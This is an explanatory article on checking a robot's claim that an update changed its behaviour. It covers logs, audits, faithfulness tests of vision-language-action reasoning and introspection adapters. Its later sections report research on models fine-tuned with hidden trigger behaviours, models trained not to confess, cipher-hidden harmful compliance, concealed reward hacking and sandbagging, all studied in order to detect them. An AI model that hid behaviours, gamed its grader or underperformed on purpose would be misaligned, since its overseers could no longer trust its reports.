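# When a robot says an update changed its behaviour: logs, audits and accountability

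## What can change in a robot, and what its report claims

Robots that work among people run on software that other people can change after the robot enters service. Any such change from outside is an update. It may be new model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does), new code, a different setting, a new standing instruction, edited data in the robot's memory, or a new version of a remote model that the robot calls over a network. Many of these robots can talk, and when one starts to behave differently and somebody asks why, it may answer that it received an update. This answer is a self-report, which is anything a robot says in words about its own behaviour and what caused it. To check whether it is true, an investigator needs records of what the robot did and what people changed in it, and usually some experiments.

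A video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, which spread in the first days of September 2026, illustrates how much can be learned about an incident without such records. The shop, Volga Store, uses a humanoid robot called Syoma as a sales consultant and an attraction. According to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*, the shop posted the footage on Instagram on 31 August. A customer holds out his hand, the robot does not take it, and the man gives it a light push. The robot then moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, and keeps moving when employees step in, until one of them grabs it from behind. Nobody reported an injury. In a statement that appears in Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, the shop called the cause a mystery and joked that Syoma was undergoing an "emotional restart".

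Several explanations fit these pictures. One is balance control. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, a humanoid that is suddenly pushed shifts its body, swings its arms or steps to bring its centre of gravity back to a stable position. If the sensors are disturbed or the software misjudges the direction, the correction can carry the robot towards whatever is nearby. The robot may also have simply started a stored routine. Some reports identified Syoma as a G1, a humanoid for which the Chinese maker Unitree offers both combat routines and remote control, but ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* points out that nobody has confirmed the model or matched the movements to such a routine. A remote operator is also plausible. An executive at RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP that most humanoids people see are remotely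 controlled or follow very specific routes and tasks, according to Mediafax's *Roboții prepară cocktailuri și aleargă la maraton* (2026).

The shop may also have staged the whole thing. El Periódico's *La verdad detrás del vídeo viral de un robot que ataca* (2026) reports that this view gained ground online, partly because of the post's joking tone. The tone is weak evidence, since a shop may also joke about a real malfunction. The shop's habit of making comic videos with the robot, which Aktuálně.cz mentions, is somewhat stronger evidence. But a wall camera records only the robot's outward movements. A record of the motor commands could show whether the balance controller or a stored routine produced the kicks, and a connection log could show whether anyone was steering the robot. ENTER.CO found no public technical explanation.

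### The layers of a robot

A current robot combines several systems, often from different companies. The policy is the part that turns observations and instructions into movements. In many new robots, it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. The part that talks may be separate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google robot models, describes an orchestrator, which reasons about the task and can call tools, and a separate VLA, which translates the orchestrator's instructions into low-level actions. In a robot built this way, different networks would most naturally produce the robot's statements and its movements, which is one reason to doubt that the statements explain the movements.

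| Layer | What it does | How somebody can change it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure the surroundings and the robot's own joints | Replace or recalibrate a camera; install new code that reads it |
| Policy, often a VLA | Turns observations and instructions into movements | Send new weights, usually after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) |
| Language model | Talks with people, plans, instructs the policy | Send new weights; rewrite its standing instructions |
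| Safety controller | Slows, corrects or stops movements that break a limit | Install new code; move the limit |
| Settings | Hold values such as top speed | Edit them on a service screen or a phone |
| Memory | Holds maps, past tasks, preferences | Load, edit or delete stored data |
| Remote services | Run models or fleet control on a company's servers | Change the server, with no new file on the robot |

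The safety controller deserves a closer look, because it decides how much a change in the other layers can do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of how AI-driven robots fail and how their makers and users can govern them, describe one common form, the control barrier function. The designer writes a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* and counts as safe every state in which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. A filter outside the learned policy checks each proposed command before it reaches the motors, and corrects any command that would take the robot out of the safe set. For the distance to people, a simple choice would be

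*h*(*x*) = *d*(*x*) − *d*_min,

where *d*(*x*) is the distance to the nearest person and *d*_min the smallest distance allowed. With *d*_min at 1 m, a policy with new weights could propose passing at 0.4 m all day and the robot would still keep its metre. So if a robot that used to keep 1 m now passes at 0.4 m, either the old distance was a habit of the policy that no filter enforced, or somebody lowered the limit or disabled the filter, or the robot's measurement of *d*(*x*) is wrong.

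A single update can bundle changes to several layers of a robot. In November 2026 the Chinese company Noetix Robotics sent version 3.2.0 of its software to Bumi, a humanoid already on sale. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) lists the additions: voice access to an audio service, music for the dance function, a phone control for turning voice response on or off, control of several robots together through the cloud, and an automatic storage sequence when the battery falls below 5%. If Bumi packed itself away for the first time that week, its owner could rightly attribute this to the update. The owner could be less sure about the cause if Bumi started to dance, because somebody might have programmed the movements remotely, which the update also made possible.

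### Causes that are not updates

A robot's behaviour can also change when its software hasn't. Sensors drift out of calibration and motors lose strength. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose camera mount shifts after a knock. The robot now places an obstacle farther from its path than it really is, so the planner chooses a route with too little clearance. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and no new image corrects the error. If the collision monitor relies on the same estimate, it accepts the route too. The robot's log would look normal because it would show a comfortable distance to the obstacle, even though the real distance was much smaller.

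Changes in a robot's surroundings or load can also make it move differently under an unaltered policy. Examples include new lighting, a polished floor, a heavier load or a row of parked beds. The map or notes that a robot writes into its own memory as it works can have the same effect, but these are not updates, because nobody outside the robot made them. Many learned policies also involve chance. The network gives a range of possible movements and the software picks one at random, so a robot may pass people widely on one trip down a corridor and closely on the next. Chance can fairly easily explain a single close pass, but it is a much less likely explanation for a lasting shift over a hundred passes. A human operator may also have taken over for a few minutes, with a different sense of what counts as close.

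Two of the survey's observations complicate this sorting. First, maintenance work or a configuration change can alter what a robot senses, or how quickly it stops, without triggering a review. Such a change is an update, but investigators may later find no record of it and blame wear. Second, robots that receive the same faulty update can all develop the same fault, whereas a bent camera mount affects one machine. Whether other robots on the new version also changed is therefore a useful first clue and easy to check, but it isn't conclusive, since robots in one building also share its floors and lighting.

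### A hospital robot that passes too close

The Texas company Diligent Robotics told CBS News that its delivery robot Moxi, which fetches lab samples, linen and medication, was in use at 25 hospitals across the United States (*Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*, 2026). When it announced the second generation of the robot, Diligent Robotics (2026) said that the first had often had to move conservatively, that the new one could move "with more confidence without compromising safety", and that experience from the fleet would feed into software updates. The company was describing a new machine with new sensors and a faster computer, and did not measure the effect of an overnight update. Still, its account makes it easy to imagine a hospital robot becoming less cautious from one software version to the next.

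In an invented case, a hospital delivery robot has kept 1 m away from people in the corridors for as long as the staff remember. One morning it begins to pass them at 0.4 m. When someone asks why, it says, "I received an update last night." The night before, the company that supplies the robot's model had sent new policy weights, a technician had raised a speed setting, and a nurse had told the robot to hurry.

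Any of the three could have made the robot pass closer. The supplier may have fine-tuned the weights on recordings in which robots that passed closer finished sooner. A higher speed may make the route planner accept less clearance to save time, or leave the robot too little room to swing wide. The language model may have added the nurse's "hurry" to every instruction it has given the policy since. Her remark was an ordinary command if it affected only one delivery. But if the robot stored it as a preference of the ward, she made an update, because she changed the robot's stored data from outside, probably without knowing it.

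### Four claims in one sentence

Taken literally, the robot's sentence states that an update happened and when. But it was the answer to a question about a cause, so whoever hears it will take it to mean a good deal more:

1. An update happened.
2. It touched something that governs how close the robot passes people.
3. Without it, the robot would still keep 1 m.
4. It came from a particular source.

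The update record is the document to check for whether an update happened. It lists what somebody changed in the robot, when, who did it and on whose authority. People forget to make entries, so comparing the robot's current software with a copy of yesterday's gives better evidence. In the hospital, the claim that an update happened is true of at least two changes, one to the weights and one to the speed setting, and it doesn't specify which is meant.

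To learn whether an update changed what governs the passing distance, an investigator has to know how the robot is built and exactly what differs between the two versions. If the supplier had sent only new music for the loudspeaker, the robot's statement would be true but irrelevant. An engineer can often trace the connection by reading the settings and ordinary code. This mostly fails for weights, because fine-tuning shifts a great many numbers at once and nobody can tell by reading them which ones keep the robot a metre away from a nurse. The practical way to find out is to run the robot with and without the new weights, which already means testing the next claim.

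No log can show that the robot would otherwise have kept its distance, because that did not happen. Testing the claim takes an experiment, either a rollback, which puts the earlier version back into service, or a replay, which runs the old and new policies on the same recorded or simulated situations. Three changes in one night complicate the test. Suppose the new weights alone would have brought the robot to 0.4 m, and so would the speed setting alone. If either one is undone, the robot still passes at 0.4 m, so each seems to have made no difference, but the distance returns to 1 m once both are undone. The counterfactual claim is then true of the two updates together but not of either one alone. Each of the three changes can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations.

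"Received" implies a sender, and most listeners will think of the manufacturer. Evidence of the source would be a digital signature on the supplier's file, the technician's login on the service screen, or a record that ties the nurse to her words. Some hospital robots already have the means to make this last kind of record. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) describes staff who swipe a badge to load the robot and then tell it where to go. A remark in a corridor leaves no such record unless the robot stores it with the speaker's identity. Even when the source is certain, the cause can remain open, because the supplier may admit that it sent the weights but deny that they affected the distance.

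### Logging, auditing and accountability

Logging, auditing and accountability are often used interchangeably, but a hospital could have any one of them without the others. Logging means storing events as they occur. A data recorder, which may be a device or a piece of software, keeps what the robot sensed, decided and did, while people or automatic tools keep the update record. Auditing means that somebody, preferably with no stake in the answer, examines those records to answer a question. It needs an audit trail, in which the recorder's log and the update record are linked closely enough for an outsider to reconstruct events, such as a pass at 0.4 m under a particular set of weights and speed setting. Auditing also has to cover hardware, because a bent camera mount would not show up in a version number. Yang and colleagues count software auditing among the things that carry over unchanged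 from ordinary AI, and hardware auditing among those that have no counterpart there. Accountability is an obligation on a person or an organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. In the invented case it might fall on the supplier, the manufacturer, the technician's employer, or the hospital as the deployer, the organisation that uses the robot. Neither an excellent log nor the robot's own first-person statement settles which of them is accountable.

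## How a robot produces an explanation of its own behaviour

The hospital robot could have produced the sentence "I received an update last night" in at least four ways. A programmer may have written it in advance. A language model may have composed it from the robot's log, or without any log. Or the robot may be repeating reasoning that it wrote out before it moved. Staff would hear the same words in each case, but their value as evidence depends on which mechanism produced them.

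### Four origins of the same sentence

The simplest mechanism is a fixed message. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reports that before large language models became common, robots explained themselves with hand-written labels for frequent events such as failures, or with templates that software adapted to the situation. For updates, a programmer could have the robot compare its version number with the one it stored at the previous start, and play a fixed update message if the two differ. The message is true as long as people change the number only when they install something new, but false if a technician reinstalls the same software under a new number. The check also misses updates that a supplier makes to a model on its own server, because these don't change the version number on the robot. Since the check doesn't measure how the robot moves, even a true message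 is not evidence that the update changed the passing distance.

A language model can give a better explanation if it reads the robot's log. Kunze, Gunes and colleagues propose such a system for accident investigators in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*. Software searches a network of linked facts, including entries from the robot's data recorder, for the part relevant to the investigator's question. A language model then uses that part to word the answer. In their invented dialogue, an investigator questions a robot arm after it has injured someone. The arm answers that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29 and that it detected unusual forces at 10:34. Both answers report log entries, and the investigator still has to work out the cause.

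From a system like this, "I received an update last night" is true if the log contains a correct entry and the model has retrieved it. It can be false because the entry is wrong or because the model mistakes a download for an installation. An unsupported causal claim is a subtler error and seems more likely. If the log shows new weights at two in the morning and the first close pass at seven, a language model can easily join the two with "because", although the log records only their order. Kunze and colleagues, who present a proposal without an accuracy test, list as an open problem that nobody can guarantee the language model will reason properly from the facts, even when the software retrieves the right ones.

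Several groups have built systems that explain a robot's behaviour. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, describe RONAR, which narrates a real robot's experience from its recorded data. They compared it with earlier methods and tested whether it made recovery from failures more efficient. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) presents a chat system that explains the log messages of robots running the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework. An estimated 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least one ROS package. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), the system uses the robot's knowledge base to compare different runs of a task, and the language model only puts the result into words. The test data came from 18 runs of an inspection task with one human partner.

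An explanation can help an operator free a stuck robot and still be wrong about why it got stuck. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) measured accuracy on an easier problem. It asked several language models which components of three robot systems exchange messages, and checked the answers against the systems' actual structure. Mean accuracy was 98.22%, ranging from 95.33% for the weakest model to 100% for the best. Most of the 300 wrong answers, out of 11,070, concerned the largest system and a single type of question, about messages that involve parameter changes. Such errors matter if the aim is to find out whether somebody changed a setting. More importantly, these answers could be checked against a known structure, whereas checking a robot's answer to "why did you pass so close?" would require an experiment that nobody has yet run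 when the robot answers.

A language model without access to the log can draw only on the conversation, its standing instructions and what it learned in training. If the instructions include the date of the latest software version, it can answer correctly. Otherwise, "I received an update" is only a plausible reply when someone remarks that the robot has changed. In the hospital the sentence would be true, but the robot might have said the same if nobody had changed its software overnight. New weights have no label that the model could look up, and they may belong to a different network from the one that generates the robot's speech. Some researchers train models to describe what fine-tuning changed in them, but ordinary language models have not had this training.

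Listeners are unlikely to notice whether a robot is guessing or reading from its record. Sakai and Nagai (2021) note in their survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, that people commonly believe a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct. The survey also splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". If a robot fetches a drink from the pantry instead of the refrigerator, it could answer "how come?" with "your brother drank the cold one this morning" and "what for?" with "so that you can have a cold one later". The hospital robot's sentence answers "how come?", while "to deliver the samples sooner" would answer "what for?", and they could both be true.

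The remaining mechanism is reasoning text, which mostly deals with the scene and the goal. Some VLAs write a few sentences about what they will do before they produce a movement, which researchers call chain of thought. The hospital robot might write that a nurse is ahead on the right, that the delivery is urgent and that it will pass on the left without slowing. It could mention an update only if something in its input mentioned one. Even then, the text could be false, because the update may not have happened or may not have influenced the movement. The text could also explain the close pass quite well but leave out the update that made close passes normal. Because the robot writes this text before it moves, an experimenter can change the text and see whether the movement changes.

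### Changing the reason to see whether the action changes

A faithful explanation names what actually produced the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn this into a condition that an experiment can test. Let *o* be what the robot observes, *a* its action, and *z*₁ to *z*_K the steps of its reasoning. In their driving model *K* is 3: a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre. The experimenter overwrites step *k* with a different text *z*′ₖ, which the notation marks with "do". The reasoning is faithful if

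*p*(*a* | do(*z*ₖ = *z*′ₖ), *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁) = E[*p*(*a* | *z*_K)],

where E is the average over the later steps that the model writes when it continues from *z*′ₖ. The left side gives the probability of each action after the overwriting. The right side gives the probabilities that would result if the action depended on nothing except the last reasoning step, which in turn followed from the overwritten one. If somebody replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the road ahead still suggests going straight.

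Taken literally, this standard allows the camera image to affect the movement only through the text. Few robots could work like that, because text such as "Pass on the left" does not give the motors the position of the nurse's elbow. Most experiments therefore test only whether changing the text shifts the action in the corresponding direction.

Since such interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues also define a consistency test that needs only the finished text and action. It checks five pairs: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the movement fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the trace scores their product, so a single failure brings it to 0. Given a perfect judge, faithful reasoning always scores 1, because each step came from the one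 before, but unfaithful reasoning can also score 1. Suppose the hospital robot writes "delivery urgent, space on the left, pass close" and passes at 0.4 m. All five checks succeed, but if the new weights would have taken it past at 0.4 m whatever the text was, the reasoning had no effect on the movement.

In practice, a driving model's text can match its actions even when the text's meaning does not influence them. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving models in a simulator and found that ORION's actions agreed best with its text. At low speed, when the text called for acceleration, the action matched in 96.5% of cases. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling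 the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps, 0.429 m), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, at 0.846 m.

The actions of another model in the comparison, Alpamayo 1.5, matched its own text less well but changed when the text was edited. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car in the way on an empty road, the model drove 20.1 m less than normal over 5.9 seconds. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency. In one scene, the model wrote that it should accelerate through a green light, although a yellow left-turn arrow applied to its lane. With corrected text, it slowed towards a stop. In the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives, automatically correcting the reasoning cut the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67%.

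Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, conclude that reasoning and driving are only weakly coupled. They edited the reasoning of four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and subtracted the change caused by paraphrasing alone, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. Their disagreement with Nguyen and colleagues comes partly from this choice of comparison, since an effect can be statistically clear and still much smaller than the effect of blanking the cameras. The setting also matters, because Nguyen and colleagues ran Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably weakened its vision. They treat their own effect sizes as upper bounds.

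Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes out its reasoning before each short sequence of movements, by replacing or removing that text in the same 100 simulated episodes. The model completed 86% of tasks with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of the last three rates differed from the first by a statistically significant amount. When the text stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not noticeably move in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since a gripper that already holds an object need not move when the text mentions grasping, but the opposite movements are hard to explain.

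Yet Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, steered the same model by changing its reasoning text. They first corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and success over ten tasks fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning that the model writes when the instruction is right, success rose to 59.3%, with an improvement on all ten tasks. The scene allowed ten different goals, and only the inserted text named the right one. In the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the arm had the correct instruction throughout. The text seems to matter most when nothing else specifies what to do, so one test cannot establish that a model's reasoning is faithful in general. A hospital robot with a clear destination and a good view of the corridor is closer to the arm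 in Karnik and colleagues' experiment, where the text hardly mattered.

### Training and checking for agreement

An update can also change how a robot moves without changing its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues looked for this in the Alpamayo family by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. For each of 200 driving scenes, an annotator saw the image and both versions' reasoning, then judged whether the two pieces of reasoning differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

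Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the newer version also reasoned better. But it often improved where the two versions' reasoning was equally good or equally detached from the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and accuracy weak and inconclusive, which is fair for 200 scenes split into several groups. The study was also observational, as nobody edited the reasoning. Still, it gives an investigator good reason not to assume that behaviour stayed the same after an update just because the reasoning did.

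They then tried to train the agreement in. They built a critic, Pinocchio, that scores the five consistency checks, and used its scores as a reward alongside driving accuracy. The critic learned from the verdicts of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed all five checks was:

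| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Rewarded for path accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and for reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and by the critic | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The critic thus raised consistency by 18 percentage points over training on accuracy alone, but slightly reduced accuracy. Greater consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. Gemini also judged this final test, so the model had in effect been trained to score well with its judge. A harder trial used 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to include a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The newly trained model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of the scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

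A robot's makers can check each action against the robot's written plan before it acts, without retraining it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What You Say* with a simulated arm that writes plans such as "pick up the soup". The model proposes ten sequences of movements, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and a separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes. It succeeded 94–97% of the time on familiar tasks, and it beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of learned skills. When the camera angle and background changed, success dropped to 45%, which was more than 17% ahead of the next-best method. Inference for ten candidates took 347 milliseconds, so the added delay was modest. Outside simulation, the robot would need a good predictive model of its surroundings,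 and the check cannot help if all ten candidates are bad.

With this check, the written plan affects what the robot does, because a different plan would lead the checker to choose a different movement. In the hospital, the check could stop a robot that writes "keep 1 m from the nurse" and then heads for a gap of 0.4 m. But it only compares the movement with the plan and doesn't test the reason given for the plan. If the robot wrote "pass at 0.4 m, because of last night's update" and then left a 0.4 m gap, the movement would pass the check even if no update had taken place.

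### A placebo test for updates

The hospital robot explains a close pass after it happens, so editing the explanation cannot change the pass. An experimenter has to change the cause and see whether the explanation changes with it. Manalu and colleagues did this with images. They took an object that a model's reasoning had named as important, erased it from the camera frames, and had the model reason and plan again. To test "I received an update", the experimenter would change the update.

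The test has two parts that vary independently: whether somebody really updates the robot, and whether somebody tells it so. After each combination, people ask the robot the same neutral question, such as "Why did you pass at that distance?", in many different situations, and count how often it names an update. Three idealised robots would give quite different results:

| Condition | Answers from an accurate update record | Repeats what people tell it | Has a stock excuse |
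|---|---|---|---|
| Updated and told | Names an update | Names an update | Names an update |
| Updated, not told | Names an update | Does not | Names an update |
| Not updated, but told | Does not | Names an update | Names an update |
| Neither | Does not | Does not | Names an update |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot attributes its behaviour to an update in 12 of 100 answers when nothing has happened, in 15 after an update it wasn't told about, and in 88 after being told about an update that was never installed. The false announcement raised the rate by 76 percentage points, while the real update raised it by 3, which could easily be chance. This robot's statement that an update changed its behaviour would be evidence that someone had told it about an update, but almost no evidence that one had been installed.

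How a tester should tell the robot that it has been updated depends on how the robot produces its explanations. If the robot gives a fixed message, the tester changes only the version number. If it summarises a log, the tester adds a false entry to a copy of the log on a test machine, because a false entry on a robot in service would corrupt records that an investigator needs. If it uses a language model without access to the log, a spoken remark is enough. Strictly, changing the version number is itself an update, so "not updated" has to mean that nobody changed anything that affects how the robot moves.

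Installing software usually involves a restart, which may itself have effects, so the robots that get no update should have the identical files reinstalled and then restart too. Nguyen and colleagues used a comparable control when they edited reasoning. They put each model's own text back through the editing procedure and found exactly zero difference in 24 experiments, which showed that the procedure itself did not affect the car's movement. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a placebo. None of the groups that edited or scored robots' reasoning told a robot about an update that had not happened, or hid a real one from it.

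A robot that answered correctly in all four conditions would have shown only that it can report whether an update took place. To test whether it can tell a cause from a coincidence, the tester would install an irrelevant update, such as new music for the loudspeaker, and on the same night shift the camera mount so that the robot misjudges distances. If the robot then attributes its close passes to the update, it has read its record correctly but given the wrong explanation.

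## Models trained to describe what fine-tuning changed in them

A robot could pass the placebo test by reading an accurate update record. It is less clear whether a model could work out what an update did to it without a record or anyone telling it. New weights change what the network computes, and the network might be able to describe part of that change.

Language models can sometimes describe what fine-tuning changed in them without being trained to do so. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 with models fine-tuned on examples that displayed a behaviour but did not describe it. Betley and colleagues called the ability behavioural self-awareness. It is unreliable, especially when the behaviour appears only under a narrow condition. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy,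 Yang and colleagues gave models of three sizes a variety of habits and then asked the models about them. Fewer than 10% of the answers named the habit, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. Such answers are of little use to an investigator, so several groups have tried to train the ability.

### Putting a weight difference into words

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for correctly answering, in plain language, a question about the difference between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. The method uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a large table of numbers. A 5,000 by 5,000 table, for example, holds 25 million numbers. The adapter adds to this table the product of two thin tables, say 5,000 by 16 and 16 by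 5,000, which together hold only 160,000. Training adjusts only the numbers in the thin tables.

To train such an adapter, Goel and colleagues needed many weight changes whose effects they already knew. They made these by fine-tuning 4,760 copies of a language model, each to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100 without entering the code. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On copies of a small model called Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Without the code, the copies' replies in conversation revealed almost nothing about their topics. A separate model that guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

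The adapter had learned something rather narrow, though. Goel and colleagues trained another one to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored 4.22. When they swapped the two adapters, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about what a direct question achieves with no adapter. They also retrained the topic adapter to name the secret code instead of the topic, and it got 0 of 100 right in each of the five models they tried. They suggest that naming the trigger is the harder problem, much as listing what a computer program can print is easier than finding the one input that makes it print "yes". This would matter in the hospital if the new weights made the robot pass close only when a delivery is urgent. A report of this kind might describe the close passes but leave out that they depend on urgency.

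### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and to many kinds of behaviour. They first implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of the model. To make a copy that adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling, they instructed the original model to behave that way, discarded the answers that did not show the behaviour, and fine-tuned a copy on the rest without the instruction. Other copies worked references to tidal pools into any subject, played down fire risks or always recommended the cheapest house. For each copy, the researchers wrote a correct first-person description, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

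They then trained one adapter across all these copies. Let *M* be the original model, Δᵢ the weight change that implanted behaviour *i*, and *A* the adapter. The sign ⊕ means that somebody has applied a change to the model. For a general question *x* ("Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?") and the correct description *y*, training minimises

*L*(*A*) = −E[log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ *A*)],

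where *p* is the probability that the changed model, with the adapter attached, gives the correct description, and E is the average over copies and questions. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Only *A* changes during training. The questions mostly do not reveal which copy is answering, so Δᵢ is the only thing that separates the copy with the spelling mistakes from the one with the tidal pools. To make the loss small for all of them, the adapter has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ.

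An easier way for the adapter to lower the loss a little is to learn which kinds of behaviour are common in the training set and guess one of them. Shenoy and colleagues tried to discourage this with a second round of training on copies they had held back. They collected the adapter's answers, had a language model score each from 1 to 10 for accuracy, and formed pairs in which the better answer scored at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. Training then raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This improved accuracy but did not stop the guessing.

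After that, anyone can attach the adapter to a new copy and ask it what changed. The main trial used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behaviour, such as flattering the user or covertly favouring one country. All 56 had been trained not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator questioned each one with the help of an auditing tool, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. Because the investigator had ten guesses per model, these figures are not the chance that a single report is true. In the adapter's raw answers, a correct description appeared at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

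Two further trials are closer to what an accident investigator would face. In one, the researchers fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests when both request and answer were in cipher, as an attacker might do to hide the purpose of an update. A summary of the adapter's answers, limited to five guesses, included the correct one in 57.8% of runs. The answers described the effect, that the model no longer refused, but never mentioned the cipher. The other trial used a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to conceal this. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective that connected them. A robot with such an adapter might therefore report that it brakes late, cuts corners and passes people closely, but not that its training had rewarded fast deliveries.

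False reports are the main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in two models where ten earlier methods had failed to detect it reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' responses claimed some form of sandbagging, as did 15.8% of responses from models that did not sandbag. A claim is therefore about twice as likely from a model that sandbags, so an investigator who had put the chance of sandbagging at 10% should raise it to about 19% after one such response. Even that may be too high, because the researchers had no harmless model to test, only comparison models with other implanted faults. The details of the claims were also wrong. They typically described failing at some subject unless the user gives a password, which was the form of sandbagging in the adapter's training set.

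With an adapter attached, a model can also describe a behaviour that it does have but that the latest update did not cause. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench behaviours and compared copies that acquired them after the adapter was trained with copies of a model that had them all along. The new behaviours were named in 22% and 26% of answers, and the old ones in 8% and 10%. So if the hospital robot's model described a tendency to pass people closely, that tendency might predate last night's update. An investigator could check by attaching the same adapter to yesterday's version and asking the same question.

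### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the introspection adapter on eight versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The hit rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 and was hard to predict from the behaviour. It was 1.00 for a model that adds French phrases to English answers, but 0.00 for one that switches to French altogether.

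The hit rate also depended on technical choices that a supplier makes for other reasons. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught a model the same habit of adding French phrases, using the same data but changing the size and placement of the fine-tuned weights, the hit rate dropped from 1.00 to 0.10. An investigator with a new set of robot weights would not know in advance which case applied, and could not tell from the answers, because the adapter still described behaviours when it failed. For the model that switches to French, and for another that rephrases requests as appeals for cooperation, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a behaviour that the model did not have.

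Their alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), gives up on a single adapter for all versions and trains a new one for each model under audit. It needs the data that somebody used to fine-tune that model. SAR first compares the network's internal activity on this data with its activity on neutral text. For a layer ℓ, this gives

*v*_ℓ = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*_ℓ(*P*ᵢ) − *h*_ℓ(*N*ᵢ)],

where *h*_ℓ is the list of numbers the layer produces at the end of a prompt, *P*ᵢ a prompt from the fine-tuning data and *N*ᵢ a neutral one. The difference *v*_ℓ is a direction that stands, roughly, for what the model learned to do. Training then pushes the network's activity towards this direction while it answers general questions about itself. On its own, the push can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French, so another term in the loss keeps it describing things in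 ordinary English.

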